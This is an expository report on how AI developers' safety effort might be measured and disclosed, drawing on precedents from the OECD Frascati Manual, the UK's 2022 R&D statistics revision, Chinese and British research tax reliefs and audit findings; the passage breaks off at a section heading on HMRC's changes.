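# Precedents for standardizing AI safety disclosure: R&amp;D statistics, sustainability reporting and cybersecurity rules

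## What a standard for reporting AI safety effort would have to settle

A reporting standard is a set of written rules on what organizations should count, in what unit and over what period, so that outsiders can compare their figures. Statistical offices follow one when they measure research spending, companies follow others when they publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and securities regulators impose disclosure rules on listed firms. Nothing comparable yet exists for AI safety effort, meaning the staff time, money or computing power ("compute") that a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe rather than more capable. That work ranges from testing a model for dangerous abilities to research on keeping it under human control. The most important figures would be those of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic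 and Google DeepMind.

Targets for AI safety effort have been proposed without an agreed way to measure it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a laboratory might divide its compute, cites two examples. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people act as their developers intend. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of compute and the second is a share of spending. OpenAI's percentage also referred to the compute it had secured by a single date. If that stock had grown tenfold over the four years, the pledged amount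 would have been only 2 percent of the total at the end.

### Why two honest shares can differ

Much of the difficulty comes from dual-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more capable or more saleable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more likely to respect the limits its operators set, but also makes it a better product. One developer might honestly count the whole training run as safety work, another might count half of it, and a third might count none.

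Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, ran into this problem when they sorted the information that developers might report to governments and to each other. Details of the latest alignment techniques fit under both model capabilities and risk mitigation, and the paper gave no precise definition to separate the two. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defined the term, but they thought the boundaries were too fuzzy for any classification to track whether a given activity will improve capabilities.

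A standard can supply a boundary rule, a convention for deciding which activities, or which parts of an organization, go into a reported figure. For instance, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. A developer could just as easily adopt the opposite convention and count everything that improves safety as safety work, which would make its safety share look much better.

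The reported share of safety effort also depends on the total it is measured against. In the reference allocation of Gan's model, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety research therefore takes 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent of research compute.

Corporate structure raises a similar question about whose spending counts. In its survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, OpenAI cited funding from its own non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation had committed to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months, with "AI resilience" as a core focus and foundational safety research among the things it would support. A standard's boundary rule would determine whether a research grant from the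 foundation counts towards the company's safety effort.

A standard would also have to settle the unit of measurement. Staff, money and compute can give quite different pictures of the same laboratory, because a team that reads a model's outputs for signs of deception may need many people but few chips. Anthropic put safety's share of its AI research compute at about 6 percent for one week in July 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company noted that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

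Each unit also needs its own rules. Many people spend only part of their time on safety, so a headcount would overstate the effort. Statisticians instead count full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working year, so two people who each spend half their time on a task make one. Compute comes from several generations of chips, and Dean and Larsen would convert it to a single measure, such as equivalent hours on one reference chip, before calculating a percentage. A developer that reports in money can add salaries and chips together, but it then has to put a price on the hours its researchers spend on machines it already owns or leases.

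### Three questions for a reporting regime

Statisticians, accountants and regulators have faced versions of these problems before, with research, emissions and computer security. To see how far their solutions carry over, it helps to ask how they decided what counts, why organizations adopted the rules, and who checks the figures.

Besides a boundary rule, a standard needs a test for which facts are important enough to publish, which accountants call materiality. Under financial materiality, a company must disclose information that could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. Under impact materiality, it must disclose information about significant effects on people, society or the environment, whether or not investors would care.

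The two tests often agree, but in some AI safety cases they could give different results. For example, a developer might halve the team that checks whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. The cut is financially material if it exposes the company to lawsuits or loses it a large customer. If nobody could ever trace an attack back to the model, investors might see only a saving. The cut would still be material under the impact test, because the danger to the public would be the same in both cases.

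Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, think that existing sustainability standards can serve both audiences. Companies would use them to disclose how their AI systems affect people, society and the environment, and to describe the risks and opportunities for the business to investors. The standards they mean share a four-part structure (governance, strategy, risk, and metrics and targets), which they would apply to AI. Four of the five worked at Google, which would have to do such reporting, and their advice draws more on practical experience than on a test of AI reports. A safety share would fit under metrics, but the structure has no boundary rule for calculating one, so two companies could report the incompatible percentages described above under the same heading.

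Adoption is a separate problem from design. A developer that publishes a low share under strict rules risks criticism while its rivals publish nothing or count generously, so it has some reason to wait until others are bound by the same rules. Law, money, investor pressure or industry habits can overcome that reluctance. Kolt and colleagues suggest reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. That might work well for warnings about newly discovered dangers, which rivals can use. It is less clear that a developer would reveal its own safety budget to see a competitor's.

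Independent checking of reported information is usually called assurance, and the practitioner who does it is often an accounting firm. For limited assurance, the practitioner mostly questions staff and tests whether the numbers look plausible, then concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers more evidence, for example by testing the systems that produced the data and tracing samples back to the original records, then states directly whether the information is free of material error. Audits of financial statements provide reasonable assurance, which still falls short of certainty.

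For limited assurance on the share of compute used for safety, a practitioner might interview the managers who labelled the projects and ask about any sudden jump. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably need to sample jobs from the computing logs and check whether the labels are accurate.

In both cases the practitioner tests the figure against stated criteria. Professional standards require those criteria to be suitable, which should exclude an absurd definition of safety work but still allows different defensible ones. If two developers each write their own boundary rule and follow it faithfully, both can obtain a clean conclusion even though a reader cannot compare their shares.

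### Inputs, processes, outcomes and incidents

Safety effort consists of inputs, namely money, staff and compute, and is only one of the things a developer could disclose. It could also disclose processes, outcomes and incidents. Processes are how a company manages risk, such as the tests it runs before a release and who has the authority to stop one. Outcomes include how a model behaves when tested and what effects it has in use. Incidents are individual events in which something went wrong or nearly did. Kolt and colleagues include deaths and serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure and "near misses" in which the harm did not occur. Incidents could be classed as outcomes, but companies usually report them one at a time and soon after the event, so they need different rules from an annual total.

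Existing assessments of AI companies tend not to focus on inputs. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators. Many concern processes, such as the quality of a whistleblowing policy or the use of outside testers. Others concern outcomes, measured by scores on safety benchmarks, or how companies report and respond to incidents. No indicator's title refers to a share of staff, money or compute, though two indicators concern a company's own safety research and its support for outside researchers.

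*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes input measures, such as how researchers divide their time, and combines them with incidents. The aim is to track how much AI research is now done by AI systems, and whether that speeds up capabilities more than safety.

A good reason to be wary of inputs is that effort is not the same as safety. To estimate safety from effort, Gan has to assume how dangerous development is and how quickly research reduces the danger. With one budget and schedule for the extra safety compute, the model's probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the assumed starting risk. Gan presents these as results of a scenario built from risk judgments, and readers of a published compute share would have to make similar judgments themselves.

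The alternatives also have problems. A company can describe its processes at length even when they are weak. The Future of Life Institute found that leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that some of these lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Outcomes are hard to use when the worst ones have not happened, and benchmark scores are only a partial substitute. Incident counts depend on how hard a company looks, so a developer with excellent monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one. Allison-Hope and colleagues similarly complain that technology companies' transparency reports are full of numbers, such as the volume of content removed, that do not show whether performance was good or bad without an explanation.

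A developer can count the inputs to safety research every quarter from the day the work begins, even though the benefits may take years to appear. Outsiders can then notice a falling safety share before anything has gone wrong. The share is therefore useful as a sign of priorities, provided nobody mistakes it for a measure of risk.

### Five precedents

Among the older regimes, research statistics and research tax reliefs are closest to safety effort in what they measure, because they concern inputs. The regimes closest in subject, those that deal with risk and harm, mostly concern processes, outcomes or incidents, and none of them centres on how much a company spends to limit the danger.

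The Frascati Manual, the guide to R&D statistics of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tells governments how to count the money and staff that go into R&D, so it mainly covers inputs. It defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge. The manual is a relevant precedent because it had to separate research from routine technical work that can look almost the same, and dual-purpose work poses the same difficulty for AI.

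Research tax reliefs reduce a company's tax bill, or pay it a credit, based on its spending on qualifying research. Like R&D statistics, they concern inputs, and many use definitions close to those in the Frascati Manual. But under a tax relief, a company can gain money by classifying its work as research, so these schemes are the best place to look for relabelling, which means reporting existing work under a favoured category without changing the work.

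Companies use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards, to measure and report their emissions. Emissions are an outcome of a company's activities, though not the climate damage itself. The Protocol is relevant because its users must decide which subsidiaries, suppliers and customers to include in a company's total, and a developer that rents its compute or funds outside research must make a similar decision.

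The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) standards identify, for each industry, the sustainability topics most likely to matter to investors. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) also writes for investors, but its standards are general. SASB's metrics mainly cover outcomes, while a large share of the ISSB's requirements concern processes. Together, the two sets of standards show the consequences of using financial materiality as the test for disclosure and how assurance works for non-financial information.

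The cybersecurity rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk and to report material incidents. Of the five precedents, these rules are the closest to AI safety in subject, because companies must inform the public about a technical danger without giving attackers useful details.

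## The Frascati Manual: deciding what counts as research and development

In June 1963 the OECD met national experts on research statistics in Frascati, near Rome. Many governments had begun to survey research and development, but their definitions and methods differed, so a country that seemed to do more research might only have counted more activities as research. The meeting produced a common set of rules for national surveys, which became known as the Frascati Manual. The current edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), is the sixth revision.

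The aim was to compare countries' research effort and follow it over time. The statistics cover money and staff rather than discoveries, because the results of research are much harder to measure and often benefit someone other than the organization that did the work.

### The definition and its five criteria

The OECD's Frascati Manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work" that aims to add to the stock of knowledge and to find new uses for existing knowledge. The definition includes the humanities and social sciences as well as the natural sciences, and it covers three types of work. Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, while applied research seeks it for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge and produces more in order to create or improve a product or process. In antibody research, for example, developing a new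 method of classifying antibody sequences is basic research, and trying to distinguish the antibodies for various diseases is applied research. Working out how to synthesize the antibody for one disease and testing it on patients is experimental development.

A company could stretch this definition to cover much technical work. The 2015 edition therefore lists five criteria, and an activity has to meet all of them. Earlier editions contained the same ideas, but not as a single list.

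R&D must be novel. A company's findings must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so taking a competitor's product apart to learn how it works does not count. Repeating someone else's experiment can count if it reveals a discrepancy.

To count as R&D under the Frascati Manual, an activity must be creative, meaning it pursues original ideas rather than obvious ones. Processing data is routine work, but a project to develop a new way of processing data is R&D.

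To count as R&D, an activity must be uncertain, meaning that nobody can specify at the outset exactly what the result will be or how much time and money it will take. Building a prototype to test a concept that may well fail meets this criterion, but building a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate does not. The uncertainty must be scientific or technical, so doubt about whether customers will buy the product doesn't count.

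R&D must be systematic, meaning someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records. Even a small firm's work can qualify if the firm assigns a few employees to solve a specific practical problem and at least one of them is a researcher.

Finally, the work must be transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use the results or obtain them again. A company may keep its findings secret as long as it records them for its own researchers. Failures also qualify, because a firm that abandons a product and documents why the original idea did not work has still added to the stock of knowledge.

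Whether work meets the criteria depends on its purpose and context, which may not be visible from the work itself. A nurse taking blood is doing R&D if the test is part of a special programme for patients on a new drug, but not if it is part of an ordinary medical check. To classify the test, a statistician has to know why someone ordered it, and usually has to rely on the organization concerned for that information.

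### Hard cases

Many of the borderline rules concern when research becomes ordinary production. Prototypes normally count as R&D. A company developing a pump for corrosive liquids might build several, run them with different chemicals, and use the failures to improve the design. All of that is R&D, because the results feed back into development. The R&D ends once the company has made the necessary changes and the tests have succeeded. If the company then builds more copies to meet a temporary need, their cost is not R&D, even if research staff build them.

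A pilot plant, which is a trial version of a production facility, counts as R&D as long as its main purpose is to gather experience and engineering data. The company can sell what the plant makes, and it does not subtract the income from its R&D spending. Once the company runs the plant as a normal commercial unit, the plant no longer counts, even if the company still calls it a pilot.

The Frascati Manual counts inventing a better test as R&D, but excludes routine tests, whoever performs them, and routine work to comply with inspections, standards and regulations. For example, a consumer laboratory is not doing R&D when it checks whether kettles meet a safety standard, but it is when its staff devise a substantially improved way of testing kettles. The distinction would matter a great deal for AI safety, since much of that work consists of testing models before release.

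Software is harder to classify, partly because programmers use the word "development" for nearly everything they do. A software project counts as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and its aim is to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. More efficient algorithms based on new techniques qualify, as do original encryption methods. Building a website with existing tools and running standard security checks do not. Debugging may be R&D before experimental development ends, but afterwards it is maintenance.

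For clinical trials, the OECD largely replaced judgement with a convention. Drug developers test treatments on volunteers in four standard phases, three before the authorities permit manufacture and one after. For international comparisons, statisticians can count the first three phases as R&D, but the fourth counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. This rule is crude but easy to apply, because anyone can look up when a drug was approved without having to judge how much uncertainty remained in a late trial, which would take a specialist.

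Defence projects have no such clear dividing line. The OECD excludes "pre-production development", which is non-experimental work on a system before it goes into production. Its example is a fighter-bomber that has reached the flight-testing stage. The developer may need up to ten more aircraft to make the plane work within a country's air defences. The first step is to combine components that nobody has integrated in this setting before, which takes a large and expensive programme of test flights. Much of that work is R&D, although some of it lacks the necessary novelty. Once the combined system works, the developer builds a trial batch for operational trials, which counts as pre-production development and is excluded from the R&D figure.

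The trials may then reveal a problem that requires new experimental work. The OECD calls this work "feedback R&D" and counts it in the R&D total. It does the same when technical problems in ordinary products require such work after production has begun. It accepts that nobody can define precisely where experimental development on a military aircraft stops, and leaves the decision to "engineering judgement".

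In at least one case, the OECD chose a figure that companies could report consistently over a more complete one. A mining company may do some real geological research while prospecting, but the OECD left this research out of the statistics because it found it difficult to describe in terms that would mean anything to the companies answering the surveys. That seems a sensible choice when the statistics are meant for comparison.

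### Dividing mixed projects, people and payments

When a project serves both research and an ordinary commercial purpose, the OECD counts only the extra cost of the research as R&D. Its example is the first ship in a new line of icebreakers, which may consist almost entirely of existing technology and will be used for ordinary icebreaking. If the ship costs $230 million and a conventional one would have cost $200 million, only the additional $30 million is R&D. The method requires a credible estimate of what the conventional version would have cost, which is easier to make for a ship than for an AI model trained to be both safer and more useful.

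The Frascati Manual can include or exclude a shared service as a whole, depending on its main users. A library that a laboratory maintains mainly for its researchers counts as R&D, but a company documentation centre open to all staff does not, even if it is in the same building as the research unit. If the company keeps detailed enough accounts, it may be able to assign part of the centre's cost to research overheads.

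The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, has a three-step test for software that researchers use. First, the overall project must be R&D, then the software must be necessary for that project, and finally the company must exclude any part of the cost that serves other purposes. Code that records a laboratory instrument's readings can therefore count in full, even though nothing about it is new, because the research could not proceed without it. If the company also expects to earn revenue from the software separately from the project, it must exclude the corresponding share of the cost.

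Staff time also has to be divided between R&D and other work. To calculate full-time equivalents (FTEs), statisticians divide the hours people spend on R&D in a year by the hours that people in such jobs conventionally work. A lecturer who spends 40 percent of the year on research and the rest on teaching adds 0.4 FTE, and a full-time researcher who starts at the beginning of July adds 0.5. One person can't count for more than one FTE per year, even if they work overtime.

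The count of R&D staff covers researchers, technicians who carry out specialized tasks, and support staff. This count is easy to get wrong in software companies, because the same programmers often maintain old products and develop new ones. The OECD warns of considerable bias if companies list all their in-house programmers as R&D staff.

Payments between organizations can lead to double counting. If a car maker pays an engineering firm to do research, both might report the same money. The OECD therefore separates intramural R&D, which an organization performs itself regardless of who pays, from extramural R&D, which it pays others to perform. The engineering firm would report the research as intramural R&D, and the car maker would report it as extramural R&D. National totals add up only the intramural figures.

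If the engineering firm instead supplies only routine programming for the car maker's own research project, the engineering firm reports no R&D, and the car maker includes the bill in its in-house R&D spending. By the same logic, a research grant from the OpenAI Foundation to a university would appear in the university's intramural figure, not in OpenAI's.

Governments also publish what they plan to spend on R&D. These data come from the funders rather than the organizations that do the research. Statisticians sort the budgets by socio-economic objective, meaning the main purpose of the spending, such as health, energy, agriculture or defence. A defence ministry's research into how nerve agents affect the body would go under defence. A separate classification by field of research, based on the content of the work, could place the same project under medical science.

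An objective is the closest thing in these statistics to a label for safety, but a programme with two purposes will often be classified entirely under the larger one. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) instead used a machine learning model to classify descriptions of publicly funded projects in an OECD database. The model was trained on researchers' own assessments of how relevant their work was to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. This can give a more detailed picture than a budget heading, but if researchers tend to exaggerate the social value of their work, the model will probably overstate it too.

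### How the manual became a standard

The rules come from the OECD's Working Party of National Experts on Science and Technology Indicators (NESTI). Its members include people from statistical offices, ministries and research councils, so many of the people who wrote the rules would also have to work with them. According to the OECD, more than 120 experts from nearly 40 countries and international organizations helped to write the 2015 edition. The OECD also held an open consultation. Several countries tested the five criteria in interviews with organizations that might do R&D, which provided some evidence that respondents could understand them.

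The OECD cannot force companies to answer surveys, but many national governments require them to by law. Governments had their own reasons to want comparable figures. Once they could see how their countries ranked, they began to set targets for research spending and design policies to meet them. UNESCO and the European Union helped spread the manual beyond the OECD's members.

Some countries also wrote the definition into their laws on tax and other financial support. This gave companies and governments a stake in the wording, and the OECD noted that requests for clarification often reflected "conflicting agendas and vested interests". The OECD kept the core definition almost unchanged in the 2015 revision, partly because legislation referred to it and partly because users wanted figures comparable with those of earlier decades.

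The definition became more important in 2008, 45 years after the meeting that produced the first manual, when national accountants adopted it for calculating gross domestic product (GDP). They had previously treated R&D as a running expense. That year's revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, treats it as investment, so research a company does for itself adds to measured GDP.

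### Confidential answers and what agencies check

National statistical offices check whether companies' answers are plausible. They can compare a response with earlier ones or with other sources, and call the company if something looks odd. The OECD suggests looking out for companies that report extraordinarily high capital spending on R&D year after year. It also suggests looking out for companies that report large R&D spending but hardly any other spending on innovation, since they may have counted their other innovation spending as R&D. Many offices have a dedicated unit that handles all contact with large multinationals, whose answers can shift a national total. The OECD worries that staff in these units may not know the R&D rules well enough to notice a mistake.

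None of this is an audit, because nobody publishes a conclusion about an individual company's figure. A statistical office mainly wants a reliable total for an industry or a country, so it can tolerate some errors in individual answers, especially if some are too high and others too low. It also has to keep those answers secret, so investors and competitors never see what a particular company reported and cannot challenge it.

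Confidentiality probably makes companies more honest, because they have little to gain from inflating a figure that nobody outside the statistical office will see. But it does not make them careful, and the OECD points out that companies face many reporting requirements and have limited incentives to study the guidelines. Even where the law requires an answer, a good one therefore depends on voluntary effort. Confidentiality would also be difficult to maintain for frontier AI, since a total for three or four developers could let each estimate what the others had reported.

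Some technology companies may be unwilling to separate R&D from their other work. Amazon refuses to identify R&D in its financial reports. It argued to the SEC in 2016 that it researched, designed, developed and maintained its products simultaneously, and that any attempt to separate these activities would be imprecise. However, its published accounts mention R&D tax credits, so it seems able to separate R&D for some purposes. The OECD cautions that this example may not represent what companies tell statisticians in confidence.

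### The British revision of 2022

A good definition and honest answers don't produce accurate statistics if the survey misses too many companies, as happened in the UK. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had estimated that British businesses spent £26.9 billion on R&D in 2020. In September 2022, it raised that estimate by £16.1 billion, or about 60 percent, and its 2019 estimate by £15.6 billion, although the definition of R&D had not changed (ONS, 2022).

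Business research spending in the UK is highly concentrated. The ten largest spenders accounted for more than £15 billion a year, so a survey could capture much of the money by focusing on companies already known to do research. ONS later explained that its old survey design selected companies from a list of known R&D performers. A small company that had recently started doing research could easily be missing from that list.

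The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), had its own figures from companies that claimed tax relief for research. These had long been higher than the survey estimates and were growing faster, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Revised business R&D statistics* (2022). The ONS investigated and concluded that the gap came mainly from its poor coverage of small businesses. It adjusted its method, which brought its estimates closer to HMRC's. But the tax figures were an imperfect benchmark, because companies had a financial incentive to relabel ordinary work as research.

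The ONS applied the new method to national totals from 2014 onwards but to detailed breakdowns only from 2018, so users could no longer compare industries or regions over a longer period. It was also unsure how the extra spending was distributed. In November 2022 it asked the UK's official statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, to suspend the breakdowns' status as National Statistics, a mark of quality, and the regulator agreed.

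For its 2022 survey, the ONS introduced a new sample that no longer relied on the list of known R&D performers. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on Quality Assessment* (2024), the sample grew from 4,000 businesses to about 37,000, and the number of detailed questionnaires rose from 400 to 8,000. The regulator praised the change but noted the extra burden on companies. An outside body therefore does review British R&D statistics, though it examines the ONS's methods and not the accuracy of any one company's answer.

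The ONS also revised its estimate of universities' R&D. Switching to data from the universities' own costing system changed the figure by about £4.9 billion, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *R&D in UK economic strategy*.

The new business figures lifted the UK's measured R&D spending to about 2.4 percent of GDP, the target the government had set, without any additional research. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, quoted Josh Martin, an adviser at the Bank of England, as saying "it feels like the target was wrong". The calls for fixed shares of AI budgets or computing power to go to safety run the same risk, because a change in the counting rules could meet such a target without any extra safety work.

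### Software, AI and the next edition

A new edition of the manual does not appear imminent. According to the draft software annex of February 2025, NESTI did not envisage a wholesale revision "for the time being" and planned to issue additional guidance within the framework of the 2015 edition. The OECD published the final software guidance that June. A future revision remains possible, and *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual* (Galindo-Rueda and López-Bassols, 2022) contains voluntary model questions for business surveys that were drawn up partly with one in mind.

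The draft annex goes through a machine learning project stage by stage. Preparing data is R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project, so a company should leave out the cost of data that it also needs for its daily business. Designing and training a model will in most cases be experimental development at best, even if the engineers call it research. The draft compares evaluating a finished model to a phase 3 clinical trial. Whether the evaluation counts as R&D depends on whether the research needs it and what kind of uncertainty it resolves. Deployment resembles a phase 4 trial, and there is a strong presumption against counting monitoring and maintenance.

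These rules may work less well as automation advances. The OECD expects that automation could turn much of machine learning development into routine work, which might then no longer qualify as R&D. The 2015 edition also treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires every R&D project to involve a researcher. That condition was uncontroversial at the time, but it will be harder to apply as AI systems do more of the research.

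R&D projects can involve several technologies at once, which complicates surveys that ask about each one. The United States asks companies what percentage of their R&D was for software, and the answers came to nearly 43 percent of business R&D in 2021. Companies include the full cost of any R&D project with a software application, even if it has other applications, so the percentages for software and the other technologies in the survey can add up to more than 100. This avoids splitting dual-purpose work arbitrarily, but the shares can't be added together to get a budget.

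The OECD has developed a way to estimate investment in AI as a whole without a new survey. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) divides AI investment in the European Union into skills, R&D, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. It takes published figures, mainly from the national accounts, and multiplies each by an estimate of the share that concerned AI, based on data on patents, academic programmes and the workforce. As a simplified example, if the share for an industry's R&D were one tenth, a tenth of its R&D spending would count as AI investment. The method shows roughly how AI investment is distributed across countries, but its categories do not separate safety research from other AI research.

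## Research tax relief: what happened when the label carried money

A company gains almost nothing by exaggerating its research in a confidential statistical survey. Research tax reliefs use a similar definition of research to determine which companies receive money, so a manager who would have left a doubtful project off a survey form has a reason to include it in a tax claim.

The money also creates a market for advice. More than 90 percent of British claimants use an agent, according to HMRC (2023). HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the illustrative case of a small restaurant whose agent persuades it that developing recipes counts as R&D. The restaurant receives £4,000, and the agent keeps £1,600 of it. A year later HMRC rejects the claim and demands the full £4,000 back with interest, though the owner may never have meant to cheat. Statistical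 surveys don't create a market for such agents, because companies gain no money by reporting more R&D in them.

### A tax definition beside the statistical one

HMRC describes the British tax definition of R&D as based on an international standard, and it has much in common with the Frascati Manual, including much the same rules for failed projects and prototypes. Under the government guidelines reproduced in HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty. The advance has to be in the field's overall knowledge or capability, not just the company's own. If a competent professional in the field could readily work out the answer, there is no uncertainty.

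One employee can do both qualifying and ordinary work. In an example from HMRC, an engineer's routine activities at a production plant do not qualify. She then starts a project to design a packaging tool that uses less material, which can qualify because it is not clear how to do this and she plans systematic trials to find out.

The British tax definition of R&D is narrower than the Frascati Manual's in that it excludes the arts, humanities and social sciences, including economics. Suppose a retailer's economists develop a theory of how shoppers react to shortages, test it in a planned series of experiments and document the results. The project could meet all five Frascati criteria, but it would not qualify for tax relief because the tax definition does not count economics as science. Writing software to analyse the data would not qualify either, unless the software was itself an advance,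 such as a new kind of algorithm. For the same reason, an AI developer's research into how its models affect employment could count as R&D in official statistics but not for tax relief.

The tax definition can also be more generous than the Frascati Manual's. It compares a project with publicly available knowledge, so a company can claim for working out a process that a rival already uses but keeps secret. On a strict reading of the manual, that work is not novel, because the industry already uses the process.

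### Thresholds in China

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much ordinary spending companies had relabelled as research. It studied China's InnoCom programme, which taxes qualifying high-tech companies at 15 percent. To qualify before 2008, a company had to spend at least 5 percent of its revenue on R&D. A reform that year lowered the standard tax rate for domestic companies from 33 to 25 percent and replaced the single R&D threshold with three: 6 percent of revenue for companies with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4 percent for those with sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger ones.

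This design makes a small increase in R&D valuable to a company just below its threshold. A company with sales of 300 million yuan and taxable profits of 30 million might report R&D of 8.7 million, or 2.9 percent of sales. If it reports another 300,000 yuan of R&D and meets the programme's other conditions, its tax bill falls from 7.5 million yuan to about 4.5 million. It could spend the 300,000 yuan on researchers, or it could relabel that amount of its travel and office costs as research.

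The tax records covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. In 2011 unusually many companies reported R&D at or just above 3, 4 or 6 percent of sales, and each size group clustered only at its own threshold. Before the reform, companies had clustered at 5 percent. Large foreign-owned companies already had low tax rates before 2008 and little reason to join the programme, and they did not cluster then. They began to cluster at 3 percent once the reform removed their special rates. It is hard to explain all of this without the tax cut.

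To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what companies would have reported without the programme. They grouped companies by R&D as a share of sales and fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies in each group, leaving out the range that the threshold seemed to affect. They then extended the curve across that range and compared it with what companies had reported. For 2011, they found that the programme had raised average reported R&D in the affected range by about 25 percent for large companies, 17 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones.

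### Separating new research from new labels

Chen and colleagues could look for relabelling because Chinese companies record R&D under administrative expenses, along with items such as managers' travel and office equipment. These other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each size group's threshold, and there would be no obvious reason for this if companies had simply done more research. The drop was 0.8 percent of sales for large companies, 1.3 percent for medium-sized ones and 1.4 percent for small ones, or roughly a quarter to a third of the R&D each group needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no drop within each group at the other groups' thresholds, and no sign that companies had understated their sales or relabelled other kinds of cost.

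The drop is strong evidence of relabelling, but it does not prove how much relabelling took place. Companies chose whether to join the programme, so those just above a threshold may have differed in other ways from those just below it. Some may really have moved money from administration to research. Others may have checked their accounts more carefully and found research they had not counted before. An AI developer that began to record its safety work properly would likewise report more safety work without doing more.

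To estimate how much reported R&D was relabelled, the researchers built a model in which each company weighs the costs and benefits of real research against the cost of relabelling. They chose its parameters so that the simulated companies reproduced the clustering, the drop in expenses and the relationship between R&D and productivity. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D. The exact figure depends on the model, but the size of the drops in expenses makes it believable.

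The Chinese evidence also supports the argument that research tax reliefs lead to real research. Productivity rose significantly among companies in the affected range, which would be odd if they had only relabelled their expenses. The 25 percent increase for large companies is a well-identified estimate, but it measures reported R&D, so the real increase was probably smaller. Subtracting the relabelled share would not give the real increase, because 24.2 percent is a share of reported R&D, not of the increase.

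Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on how much companies benefit from each other's research. According to Chen and colleagues, it would break even if doubling average R&D across the economy raised a company's productivity by 6.9 percent. They note that other studies often find larger effects.

### Random audits in the UK

British tax relief generally rises with a company's research spending, so companies can gain money by reporting more research. HMRC at first badly underestimated overclaiming. For 2020–21, it put error and fraud at £336 million, or 3.6 percent of the cost of the relief. Compliance officers then fully audited a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies. After extrapolating from the results and adding a separate estimate for large businesses, HMRC raised the figure to £1.13 billion, or 16.7 percent. In the scheme for smaller companies,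 the estimated rate rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent.

About half of the audited claims were at least partly wrong. The officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent. In a quarter of the claims, the company had done no qualifying R&D at all, but HMRC had no specific indication of attempted fraud. In another 19 percent, the company had done some R&D but claimed too much for it. Among companies that reported less than £10,000 of R&D spending, more than three quarters of the value claimed was wrong, compared with 13 percent among those that reported over £1 million.

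These results suggest that much relabelling comes from misunderstanding or carelessness, often with an agent's encouragement. HMRC also says that some companies confuse the everyday meaning of R&D with the tax definition, and a clear definition does little to help claimants who have never read it.

The random selection was essential because the results of HMRC's other checks can't be applied to all claims. Those checks target claims that look risky, and HMRC required a correction in 77 percent of the checks it completed in 2023–24.

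A second round of random audits put error and fraud at 17.6 percent for 2021–22. The estimate for 2022–23 is now 9.9 percent, according to the accountancy firm Azets. The latest figure based on audits, in HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), is 6.4 percent for 2023–24, or £493 million, with a likely range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. The rate was 11.1 percent in the scheme for smaller companies and 3.2 percent in the scheme mainly for large ones. HMRC gives a rate of 5.3 percent for each of the next two years, but calls those figures illustrative because it does not yet have enough audit results.

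The estimate for large businesses used to be based on assumptions from other tax data. For the 2026 accounts, experienced caseworkers reviewed random samples of large companies' claims for the first time. This was a desk review, so it was probably less thorough than the full audits of smaller companies.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts, still considered the lower error rate too high and qualified the opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of overpayments of R&D relief and Child Benefit. The National Audit Office had also published a qualified opinion for 2024–25 because of errors and fraud in R&D relief.

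### What HMRC changed

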